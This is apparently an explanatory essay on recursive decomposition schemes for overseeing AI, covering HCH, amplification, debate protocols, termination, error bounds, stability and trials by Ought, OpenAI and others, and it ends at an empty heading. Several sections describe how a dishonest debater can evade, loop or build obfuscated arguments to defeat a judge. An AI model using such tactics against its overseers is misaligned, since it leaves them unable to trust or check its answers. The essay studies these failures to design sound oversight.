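A reader of Christiano's post suggested that HCH might return an answer that brainwashes Hugh into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions if the questions are not well-founded. If one of them is bad, he wrote, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

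Trained systems only approximate a tree of limited depth. Ten rounds of iterated amplification, for example, give the model roughly what a ten-level tree could provide. Another reader of the post pointed out that reaching the unlimited tree would take infinitely many training steps.

### What a depth limit does

A depth limit ends the recursion by making every question at the last level a leaf. In the debates that Li and colleagues propose, Alice and Bob go down a set number of levels, and then a human judges the remaining claim directly. In the standard setting, this number grows at most logarithmically with the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a constant number of levels.

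The limit makes the tree well-founded, but the induction also needs correct leaves, and stopping at a question doesn't make it easier to answer. Sometimes the judge can answer it anyway. With a limit of three levels below the root, the chain that starts at 7 ends with "Is 13 even?", and the judge can say no. But with a limit of four levels, the loop of the report and the ledger ends with "Is the report's figure right?", which is the question the councillor started with. The judge's guess then passes unchanged through four sound steps to the root.

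A judge who can't answer should therefore be able to say so. A reader of the HCH post suggested that a copy of Hugh could report that it didn't know how to make progress. The parent can then try a different split or remain unresolved. This prevents the limit from turning a guess into a certified answer, provided the judge recognizes it as a guess.

### A debater who keeps asking the same question

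Looping was also a problem in OpenAI's work on debate. In one version of the rules that Barnes and Christiano describe, after each round a randomly selected debater chose which part of the argument to examine next. A dishonest debater could ask the same question again whenever they were selected, so the debate could go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge understood.

Even a short argument can take many rounds under these rules. Suppose the honest debater needs ten choices in a row to reach a claim that the judge can settle, each debater gets control half the time, and the dishonest one always goes back to the start. The debate then lasts 2,046 rounds on average.

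Barnes and Christiano's solution is to attach a score penalty to each recursion. At the end of a round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither is, the debate ends. If one is, that debater chooses where to go next, and if both are, one of them is picked at random to choose. A dishonest debater who expects to lose in the end would only increase the loss by giving up points for another round.

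The payment discourages looping but doesn't prevent it, because a debater may keep paying in the hope that the judge will eventually make a mistake. A fixed budget would prevent endless looping. If each debater can pay for at most 50 choices, the debate ends after at most 100 choices.

Charging for each choice also affects honest debaters. If winning instead of losing is worth 1 point and each choice takes away 0.05 points, a debater gains nothing overall by going down more than 20 levels, even if the flaw is 30 levels down. When neither debater is willing to give up more points, the judge has to decide the round they have reached, so the charge, like a depth limit, can end the debate at a question the judge can't answer correctly.

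### A size that shrinks at every split

An evaluator can guarantee that a tree ends by giving each question a size and requiring every child to be smaller than its parent. The sizes have to be natural numbers, because fractions such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 can shrink forever. If the root has size 20, no path can go down more than 20 levels.

In the debate about primes up to 2<sup>20</sup>, the size can be the length of the range, which halves each round. In the smaller tree of primes up to 20, this size doesn't always shrink, because "How many primes are there from 1 to 10?" and its child, "Which numbers from 1 to 10 are prime?", cover the same range. Adding 1 to the size of every "how many" question fixes this, and the sizes from the root down are then 21, 11 and 10.

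We can't assign such sizes to the questions about the report and the ledger, because each question would have to be smaller than the other. We can't assign them to the chain that starts at 7 either, because natural numbers can't decrease forever.

A reader of the HCH post proposed a similar rule, under which Hugh asks the machine only questions "smaller" than his own. The reader doubted this would achieve much, since Hugh would get the same answer he would have reached alone, only faster. But the gain in speed is considerable if Hugh would need a thousand years to reach the answer alone.

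Another reader suggested passing down the list of questions already asked, so that Hugh's copies could spot a loop. This would catch the loop involving the report and the ledger, at least if nobody rephrased the questions, but not the chain from 7 to 9 to 11, which never repeats a question.

Some recursive AI systems have no such measure. A recursive language model, for example, handles a long text by writing code that cuts it into pieces and calls the model again on each piece. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) points out that the model's stopping rule does not come from the structure of the recursion. As Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, the model continues until it marks the task as finished, and nothing guarantees that it ever will.

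Roy and colleagues replace the model's own code with a fixed procedure that cuts the text into *k* parts, then cuts those again, until each piece is no longer than a chosen length τ. For a text of length *n*, the greatest depth is

⌈log<sub>k</sub>(*n*/τ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, if the text has 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each cut makes four equal parts and τ is 8,000, the procedure needs two levels and produces 16 leaves.

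In tests with nine models and four kinds of task, the fixed procedure did better than the ordinary recursive model in 29 of 36 comparisons. Guaranteed termination is probably only part of the reason, since the procedure also prevents crashes caused by faulty code. The procedure doesn't guarantee correct leaves. A piece of 8,000 tokens may be short enough for the model to read but still contain a question that the model can't answer, or one that depends on a sentence in another piece.

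## When leaves and steps are only probably correct

Even in a finite tree with clear questions, judges make mistakes. Someone reading invoices all day will eventually misread one, and someone checking steps will sometimes accept one that isn't locally sound. The induction then no longer guarantees a correct answer at the root, but it still shows how the risk of error there depends on the risks below it.

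### Adding up the risks

A leaf has a local error if its answer is wrong. A step has a local error if all the children's answers are correct but the parent's answer is wrong. If a tree has no local errors, the root's answer is correct by induction, so a wrong answer at the root requires at least one local error.

Suppose the tree has *N* nodes, counting both leaves and parents, and each has a local error with probability at most *e*. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the *N* separate chances. This rule is the union bound. It holds because the sum covers every case in which something goes wrong, and counts cases with several errors more than once. Therefore

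P(root correct) ≥ 1 − *Ne*.

A tree that splits every question in two for ten levels has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 parents, which makes 2,047 nodes in total. If *e* is 0.001, the bound is 1 − 2.047, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. If *e* is 0.00001, the bound is about 98 percent.

The union bound makes no assumption about whether errors tend to occur together. This matters a great deal at the higher error rate, as the chance that all 2,047 nodes are right shows:

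| Error rate per node | Worst case | Independent errors | All errors occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 13% | 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 98% | 98% | 99.999% |

The root can be right more often than this, since errors sometimes cancel out. But if every parent needs both of its children and no errors cancel, these are also the chances of a correct root.

To guarantee a correct root 95 percent of the time, the judges of this tree can make at most one error in about 41,000 nodes. Such reliability is also hard to establish. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.00001 requires spot-checking about 300,000 independent judgments and finding no mistakes.

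Repeated checking is one way to reach such low rates. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) calculates its effect using odds, the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. If a checker accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds by four. An answer that starts with a 55 percent chance of being right has an 83 percent chance after one approval and a 95 percent chance after two.

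In one of Aksu's examples, questions split into three at each of four levels, making a tree of 121 nodes. Each node's answer must pass seven checks for the root to be right 99 percent of the time. Doubling the number of nodes adds only about half a check per node. But a correct answer passes all seven checks only 21 percent of the time, so most correct answers have to be produced again. Without checks, if the leaves are right 55 percent of the time and the steps 90 percent of the time, the chance that everything is right falls to 15 percent after one level and 0.3 percent after two.

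### Errors with a common cause

The calculation with seven approvals assumes that the checks fail independently. If all seven checkers misread the same smudged invoice, the last six approvals add nothing.

When errors on different questions have a common cause, they cluster in a few trees and leave more trees without any error, as the last column of the table shows. But when several judges of the same question share an error, asking more of them doesn't help.

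Voting has the same weakness. It works well against random slips, and language models have used it to complete a task of a million steps. But suppose that on 1 percent of questions, a shared misconception makes every judge more likely to be wrong than right. As the number of judges grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on those questions, so its overall error rate approaches 1 percent even if it is right on all the others. If each of the tree's 2,047 nodes independently has a 1 percent chance of being such a question, the majority of a very large group of judges has about a one in a billion chance of being right at every node.

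Aksu also calculates that if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.1, the share of correct votes in a committee of 1,000 varies about as much as in a committee of ten independent judges. Copies of one language model are likely to share many errors, so an evaluator gains more from adding a different kind of judge than from adding another copy.

### Uncertainty in a valid argument

Logicians studied the same problem long before anyone applied it to AI. *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) defines the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. If the premises entail the conclusion, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This follows from the union bound, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false.

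If the children entail their parent at every step of a tree, a parent's uncertainty is therefore at most the sum of its children's uncertainties, and the root's uncertainty is at most the sum of the leaves' uncertainties. For the ten-level tree, the risk is at most 1,024*e* instead of 2,047*e*. A step where the children may not entail the parent adds the uncertainty of the statement that they imply it, which an evaluator could include as another child.

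Adams and Levine also show that the bound can't be improved in general. If the conclusion needs every premise, its uncertainty can equal the whole sum, or 100 percent if the sum is larger. The lottery paradox is an example. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the statement that a given ticket will lose has a probability of 99.9 percent. Together, the 1,000 statements entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

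Redundant premises can lower the risk. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 reports. If each report has an uncertainty of 1 percent, the uncertainties add up to 1,000 percent, so there is no guarantee. The conclusion "At least 600 are Democrats" is true if no more than 29 of the 629 reports are wrong. On average, about 6.3 of them are wrong, so 30 or more can be wrong at most 21 percent of the time, however the errors are related. This conclusion is therefore at least 79 percent certain.

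If the errors are independent, the chance that 30 or more reports are wrong is less than one in a billion. Adams and Levine regard independence as an assumption about the world, which logic alone can't justify. Their comparison shows how much of our confidence in a conclusion comes from that assumption rather than the argument.

No such bound exists for steps that support their conclusion without guaranteeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the example of someone who has seen 1,000 white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Even if the premises are certain, so that their uncertainties add up to zero, a single unseen black swan would make the conclusion false.

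An evaluator can still include a supporting step in the union bound by estimating the chance that the step's children are correct and its parent is wrong. The step's usual success rate isn't enough for this estimate. In the atlas example, the upper step fails for only 5 percent of the books on the ground floor, but that 5 percent includes every reference book there.

### One false leaf among 1,024

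In Barnes and Christiano's logic example, a debater defends a false claim F with a large tree of valid steps. The uncertainties in this example do add up to 100 percent. Exactly one leaf is false, and the proof of this uses the rule that "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

The debater first splits F into A and A → F, exactly one of which is false.

From then on, the debater defends each claim X by choosing a new statement B and claiming B → X and (B → X) → X. These entail X by modus ponens. There are three cases:

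| | B → X | (B → X) → X |
|---|---|---|
| X is true | True | True |
| X is false, B is true | False | True |
| X is false, B is false | True | False |

A true claim always gets two true children, while a false claim gets one true child and one false child. So if a level of the tree contains exactly one false claim, the next level does too. The first level has two claims, one of them false, so by induction exactly one of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> leaves after *k* rounds is false.

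The simpler split of X into B and B → X would not work at the lower levels, because it would create a second false leaf if X were true and B false.

If each new statement is as likely to be true as false, independently of the others, then either child of a false claim is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds, each of the 1,024 leaves is equally likely to be the one false leaf, so a leaf chosen at random is true 1,023 times out of 1,024. A judge who checks 100 leaves misses the false one about 90 percent of the time, and needs to check 973 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

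The leaves' uncertainties add up to 1,024 × 1/1,024 = 1, so the union bound allows the root to be certainly false. In this example it is, even though every step is valid and 99.9 percent of the leaves are true. Having almost every piece correct therefore guarantees nothing about the root.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano call arguments like this obfuscated. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is too large to search, and neither knows where its few mistakes are. The honest debater can only say that each part has a small chance of being wrong.

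*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which somebody claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the claims about ranges is false. But the test doesn't reveal a factor, and there is no publicly known way to find one quickly on an ordinary computer.

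A judge may be unable to tell such an argument from a good one. In both cases, one debater says that a long argument probably contains no mistake, and the other says that it probably does. The parts the judge checks are always correct in the good argument and almost always correct in the bad one.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could probably convince a judge that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof that the test works. They worry more about ordinary subjects, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics puzzle they were studying. The dishonest debater proceeds as in the logic example, but picks subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough rounds, the debater has accumulated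 so many plausible but false assumptions that a false answer is easy to defend.

Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest trees for physics puzzles, and each was still far from complete at more than 20 questions. An expert may know an answer from experience, using concepts a layperson lacks, and then has to replace this knowledge with many small steps the layperson can follow. In one of the trees, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a leaf to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

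A reader suggested that the honest debater could argue that the other side's argument is of this kind. Someone replied in the comments that this is the obvious next step, but that the evidence may be hard to pass on. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems may have only a feeling that one approach will get messy and another won't.

Another comment explains that iterated amplification has a similar problem. A tree may contain questions that the model can't answer, and people can't always tell a good tree with the right answer from a tree with the wrong answer unless they unpack the whole tree.

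Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument if it is small enough for a search to find a single mistake, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its parts are wrong.

### How many errors a step can absorb

Whether an argument is robust depends on how its steps combine their children. If a parent holds only when all its children do, one error can overturn it. A majority can be equally fragile. In the earlier example of 99 papers, one wrongly counted paper reverses the result if 50 support the claim, but 17 must be wrongly counted if 66 support it.

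Fractional block sensitivity measures this. Let *f* be a step that turns a list of yes-or-no answers *z* into a yes or a no. A sensitive block is a set of answers in *z* that changes the result of *f* when all of them are reversed together. For 66 yeses out of 99, any 17 of the yeses form a sensitive block. Now give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*<sub>B</sub> of at least zero, so that for each answer, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity of *f* at *z*, written ρ, is the largest total weight possible:

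ρ = max Σ *w*<sub>B</sub>, where Σ<sub>B containing *i*</sub> *w*<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 for every answer *i*.

If all 99 answers must be yes, each answer is a sensitive block and can have weight 1, so ρ is 99. In a majority vote with 66 yeses, each sensitive block must contain at least 17 of them, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The measure is called fractional because blocks can share answers, with each answer's weight split between them. Without sharing, only three blocks of 17 would fit.

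| Rule | Yes answers out of 99 | Errors needed to change the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be yes | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

Adams and Levine's calculation has the same form. In their survey, any 30 of the 629 reports form a sensitive block for "At least 600 are Democrats", and 629/30 is about 21, so an uncertainty of 1 percent in each report led to an uncertainty of at most 21 percent in the conclusion.

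A low ρ also makes errors easier to find. Li and colleagues give each answer a weight *t*<sub>i</sub> so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 and the weights of all the answers add up to ρ. An evaluator then picks one child at random, with probability *t*<sub>i</sub>/ρ. If the parent is wrong and the step is locally sound, correcting the wrong children would change the result, so the wrong children form a sensitive block. The evaluator therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Repeating this over *d* levels leads from a wrong root to a wrong leaf with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

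In the tree with one false leaf among 1,024, each parent needs two children, so ρ is 2 and the probability that a wrong root leads to a wrong leaf is 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or 1/1,024. In a five-level tree where every step takes a majority of 99 answers and at least 66 agree, that probability is at least 1/4<sup>5</sup>, which is also 1/1,024. This second tree has about 9.5 billion leaves, about nine million times as many as the first, but it takes no more searching because a wrong root requires a great many errors.

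Li and colleagues also prove that no other checking method can do much better. Suppose every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, all the leaves are different questions, and a checker can only ask people about leaves, one at a time. For any checker that asks *m* questions, some other set of leaf answers reverses the root but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. To be right 90 percent of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 0.8ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions. For the tree with 1,024 leaves, that is 820 questions, even if the checker can see the entire tree and has an honest expert to help.

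The result treats human judgment as a black box that gives answers but can't be examined. In some related problems, computer scientists have found much stronger methods by using the internal structure of whatever gives the answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods would carry over to people, because using them would essentially require reading the code behind a person's judgment.

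### Stable steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues arrived at the same measure by starting from stability. They call a step stable if small errors in the children's probabilities cause only small errors in the parent. A step is ρ-stable if, when each child's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the parent's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the children's errors are related. The July 2026 version of the paper shows that a step is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ.

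The definition in an earlier version caused an error in the main theorem. That definition limited the chance of an error on each child given the answers to the earlier children, whereas the new one limits only each child's overall chance of error. Li, Xun and Chen, who joined the paper later, found and corrected the mistake.

The difference is large when errors cluster. In the earlier example, 66 of 99 answers were yes. If ε is 10 percent, the old definition gives each answer at most a 10 percent chance of being wrong whatever happened before it, so the errors are spread out and 17 or more of the 66 are wrong only about 0.02 percent of the time. The new definition also allows errors to occur in groups of 17, for instance because 17 papers use the same faulty dataset, and the majority can then be wrong 39 percent of the time. Shared errors are common enough that an evaluator would want a guarantee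 that covers them.

Stability also improves on the union bound. Suppose every leaf is wrong with probability at most ε, and every step is locally sound and ρ-stable. The risk then grows by a factor of at most ρ at each level, so the root is wrong with probability at most ρ<sup>*d*</sup>ε. For the tree with 9.5 billion leaves, this bound is about 880ε. If ε is 0.00001, the root is right at least 99 percent of the time, whereas the union bound gives no guarantee.

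Brown-Cohen and colleagues use stability to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments. They prove that under their rules, an honest debater with a correct answer does well if it can find a stable tree and answer every question in it. They also prove that an honest opponent can do well on average against a dishonest debater, even if the dishonest tree is unstable and nobody can find the mistake. The opponent needs only somewhat more computing power than the dishonest debater, but the amount it needs grows exponentially with the number of children per question, so each question can have only a few.

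The drawback is that the rules reject some correct arguments. This happens when every tree that the honest debater can find is unstable, even if each part is correct and both debaters know the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because their method can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones.

The proof also covers only the average over many questions, so the opponent may do badly on a particular one. Li and colleagues' newer rules require the same kind of stability, but under them honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. A wrong answer may still take about ρ<sup>*d*</sup> attempts to expose.

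It isn't clear how many important questions have stable trees. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that scientific conclusions might often have them, since they can rest on many pieces of evidence. Researchers who combine results from many studies already test for something similar by leaving out one study at a time. This finds conclusions that depend on a single study, but can miss those that depend on a group of studies with the same flaw.

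A mathematical proof, by contrast, usually depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check the mathematical parts of an argument and using their method for the rest. In software, tests can provide the redundancy that a proof lacks. No single test shows that a program works, but many together can make it likely, even if a few are faulty.

### Scoring a claim by what supports it

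Evaluators also need to estimate how reliable a particular piece of reasoning is. ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), which You et al. designed for this purpose, is the checker mentioned earlier that accepts as premises only claims that have already passed. It also allows for uncertainty about which claims have passed.

ARES relies on a language model to estimate the probability that some premises entail a claim. For example, if the premises are that Sarah put on her running shoes, that she stretched by the sidewalk and that the sun was setting, the model might give a probability of 85 percent to the claim that she is going for an evening run.

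ARES goes through a chain of reasoning many times. On each run, it starts with the given premises and takes the derived claims in order. The model rates each claim using only the premises and the claims kept so far, and ARES keeps the claim with a probability equal to its rating. If the model rates the first claim at 90 percent, ARES keeps it on about nine runs out of ten. A second claim that follows with certainty from the first, and has no other support, is then rated 100 percent on those runs and 0 on the others. Its score is the average across all runs, about 90 percent. ARES also accounts for redundancy, because a claim with a second line of support would keep a high rating even on runs without the first claim.

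You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. For a chain of *m* derived claims, all the scores are within ε of their exact values with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>).

Ten claims need 265 runs for a margin of 0.1 with 90 percent confidence. The guarantee covers only how close the results of those runs are to the model's own average ratings. If the model wrongly rates a step as valid, more runs will only measure that mistaken rating more precisely.

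In the tests, each method marked the steps of a chain as sound or unsound. The results below are for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The score averages performance on sound and unsound steps, and 100 is perfect.

| Test | ARES | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 64.0 | 64.3 |
| DeltaBench (long chains of reasoning) | 70.8 | 69.9 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial logic puzzles) | 90.3 | 62.8 |
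| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 63.3 | 58.9 |

The largest gain came on ClaimTrees, which You et al. built to test how errors spread. Each puzzle gives rules such as "H3 → AZ" but omits one that the argument needs. In one chain, a step used the missing rule to derive SG, and the next step correctly applied an existing rule to get from SG to C6. Several methods caught the first step but accepted the second, because it follows from the first. ARES rejected the first step and discarded SG, so it rejected the second step too. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES scored at least 89, while the other methods fell to between 30 and 40.

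ARES had only a small advantage on DeltaBench and none on PRMBench. In both tests, fewer errors spread, and the annotators didn't always mark those that did. The results also depended on the model. With Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that accepted too many steps, ARES was the best method only on ClaimTrees. Newer models may judge single steps much better, which should help ARES too.

ARES would not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It treats starting claims as independent. If those claims were the 1,024 leaves of the logic example, each with a 1,023/1,024 chance of being true, ARES would therefore give the false root a score of about 37 percent. An honest argument with the same structure and the same leaf probabilities would get the same score.

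## What failed first in trials with people and language models

The bounds on the risk at the root take the error rates below it as given. To find out which assumption fails in practice, researchers have to build trees, have people or models judge them, and trace each wrong result to its cause. Several trials since 2019 have done at least part of this.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people who each see a single step of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 percent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built a tree in support of the claim, even if it was false. In the larger trees, subclaims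 supported the root claim, and short quotes from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes to undermine each part.

The judges hadn't read the review. Each saw either a subclaim with its quotes or the root claim with its subclaims, along with the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the claim was. Judges of the root claim were told to assume the subclaims were true, so their estimates measured how strongly the subclaims supported the root claim, not whether they entailed it.

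At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates into one rating per step and accepted a tree only if every step's rating was above a threshold. The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. The trees had 207 steps in total, or about four each.

People who saw only the root claims, with no supporting tree, guessed correctly for 20 out of 51, so they couldn't tell from the claims alone which were true. With the trees, the results depended heavily on how Ought combined the estimates:

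| Rating used for each step | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (almost the lowest estimate) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of accepted trees whose root claim is true, and recall is the share of true root claims whose trees the method accepts. With the settings in the first row, the method accepted 11 trees, 10 of which had true root claims.

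Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with a precision above 0.80, so the 0.91 is probably too high. The sample is also small, and one mistake among 11 accepted trees is compatible with a true precision anywhere from 59 percent to nearly 100 percent, even ignoring how the settings were chosen. With the settings in the second row, two in five accepted trees had a false root claim.

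The settings mattered so much because judges often disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average estimate above 50 percent even when the claim was false. Using almost the lowest estimate corrects for this because one skeptical judge can then make a step fail.

Requiring every step to pass reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If judges approve each step of a good tree 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, a tree with four steps passes about half the time, which is roughly the recall in the second row.

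The extra level of subclaims made little difference. When quotes supported the root claim directly, the best settings accepted 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones. With subclaims in between, they accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. Ought had hoped to show that deeper trees work better, but these numbers are too close to show whether they do.

### Why the judges went wrong

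Ought used the settings in the second row to study the mistakes. It lists 9 false acceptances and 12 false rejections, although a precision of 0.60 implies only 8 false acceptances. A tree could have several causes:

| Cause | Trees |
|---|---|
| **False acceptances (9)** | |
| Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| A step was too complex | 8 |
| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
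| The root claim was not clearly false | 3 |
| The rebuttal quotes were badly chosen | 2 |
| **False rejections (12)** | |
| The evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree | 6 |
| It was unclear whether the root claim was true | 5 |
| The tree did not give clear enough evidence | 3 |
| A claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 |
| A subclaim was too specific | 3 |

One of the false acceptances concerned a film that China had banned. In simplified form, the tree was:

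- The reviewer is glad that the film's political statement reached the world despite the ban.
  - The reviewer stresses what the film says politically about Chinese history.
  - The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese communism.
  - The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
  - The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four subclaims could be true while the root claim is false, because a reviewer can have other reasons to be glad that a film is spreading. This reviewer liked the film's artistic view of history. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review and an expert can't use a quote to state that evidence is missing. Ought suggests letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals.

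Another false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them is a college graduate. Someone who sees only the quotes might think the claim is more than 60 percent likely, while someone who reads the whole review would put it below 10 percent. As with the atlas on the ground floor, information elsewhere cancelled the support. That information was spread over the review, so the second expert couldn't fit it into a 200-character quote.

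Many root claims were badly posed, even though the experts had tried to choose clear ones. An unclear or poorly defined claim contributed to 6 of the 12 false rejections, and a root claim that was not clearly false contributed to 3 of the 9 false acceptances. In these cases, the judges' verdict may have been as reasonable as the expert's.

Other false rejections happened because the evidence didn't divide into short pieces. A paragraph in one review describes how a decent woman named Ruth endures one rude stranger after another until she snaps. The whole paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence does. A small tree of quotes can't convey this, which is a problem for the factored cognition hypothesis and not for the induction. Ought expects larger trees to help.

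The results may not carry over to other claims, because Ought's staff wrote the ones tested and were told to choose claims that suited a tree of this size. Many judges also saw more than one step of the same tree, although the researchers tried to avoid this and excluded judges who said it had affected them.

### Debates about physics

Ought's experts finished their trees before anybody judged them. In the debates at OpenAI, two people built the tree as they argued about a physics puzzle. One honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and tried to mislead the judge. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

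Barnes and colleagues had started with a more modest test. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters in any form they liked, and online workers judged the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing and people who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, so careful judgments were hard to get. The researchers then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. They concluded that the debate rules were at fault. They set the 90 percent target because, in theory, honest debaters have a systematic advantage, which should be visible without a statistical comparison.

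The puzzles also had to be hard for judges, have answers the debaters were sure of, and be impossible to settle with a single argument. The researchers had trouble with a question about a slinky, for example, because videos showed what the toy does but the debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation of why. In later debates, Barnes and Christiano accepted judges only if they answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

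The researchers held debates until something went wrong, described the problem as precisely as they could, changed the rules to prevent it, and started again. Three main problems appeared in this order:

1. *Evasion.* In the free-form debates, the dishonest debater could avoid being pinned down. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The other pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. The researchers then divided debates into rounds, each about one claim from the round before.
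2. *Ambiguity.* Debaters now had to defend a particular claim in very little space, and the dishonest one could change what its words meant. Cross-examination was the remedy.
3. *Arguments too large to check.* Late in 2019, Barnes played both sides in the debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was sure that the distances are equal without friction, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she also had an argument for the wrong answer, based on Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and couldn't find the mistake in it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the general problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution.

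The 2020 list also includes misleading implications and looping, which the rules of that time were meant to prevent.

Evasion prevents a tree from forming, because nobody commits to the claims that would be its parts. Ambiguity violates the induction's assumption that each question has one reading. An obfuscated argument may violate only the assumption that the leaves are correct.

The order in which the problems appeared doesn't show which is most common, and Barnes and colleagues don't report how often each one decided a debate. A dishonest debater who can dodge a question doesn't need a subtler trick, so each problem may have hidden the next. The repairs also affected the order, because taking a claim out of its context to examine it made ambiguity worse.

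### Models that split their own problems

With language models, researchers can measure splitting, solving and merging separately. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, do all three. One task was to take the letter at a certain position in each word of a list and join the letters. The model could split the list into shorter lists, split those again, solve each short list directly and merge the results.

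The researchers gave the model 100 lists of each length. These are the success rates when the prompts contained only examples of other kinds of task:

| Words in the list | Splitting | Solving a leaf | Merging | Whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% | 99% | 85% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 70 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 28% |
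| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

Splitting never failed, but it is an easy step because a list can be cut anywhere. Leaves were the weakest part for lists of 10 to 50 words, and merging was the weakest for 70 and 90 words. When the prompts included examples of the same task, splitting failed only at 90 words. At that length, splitting and merging each succeeded 94 percent of the time, leaves 87 percent and the whole problem 45 percent.

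The last column shows how quickly moderate error rates add up. At the rates for 90 words, a tree with nine leaves and four merges would have no errors about 17 percent of the time if errors were independent.

Splitting a problem can do more harm than good. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues show that, if the root is right only when every part is right, splitting helps only if splitting and merging both correctly is more likely than solving the problem directly. With general examples, splitting began to help between 10 and 20 words.

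The final answer was sometimes correct even when a subproblem was broken. In a second task, the model had to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the order. The second subproblem needs the result of the first, and the model had to mark that dependency in a particular way. When it made a mistake in the marking, the second subproblem could read "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. The model was allowed to correct mistakes in the subanswers when merging them, and in these cases it ignored the subanswers and tried to solve the original problem directly.

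Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues count a success of this kind as error recovery. It is useful to someone who only wants the answer, but the tree contributed nothing to it. They give an example but don't report how often this happened, so the success rate for whole problems may overstate how well the trees worked. This recovery is also possible only on problems that the model can solve alone, where a tree is least needed.

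### A million steps without a mistake

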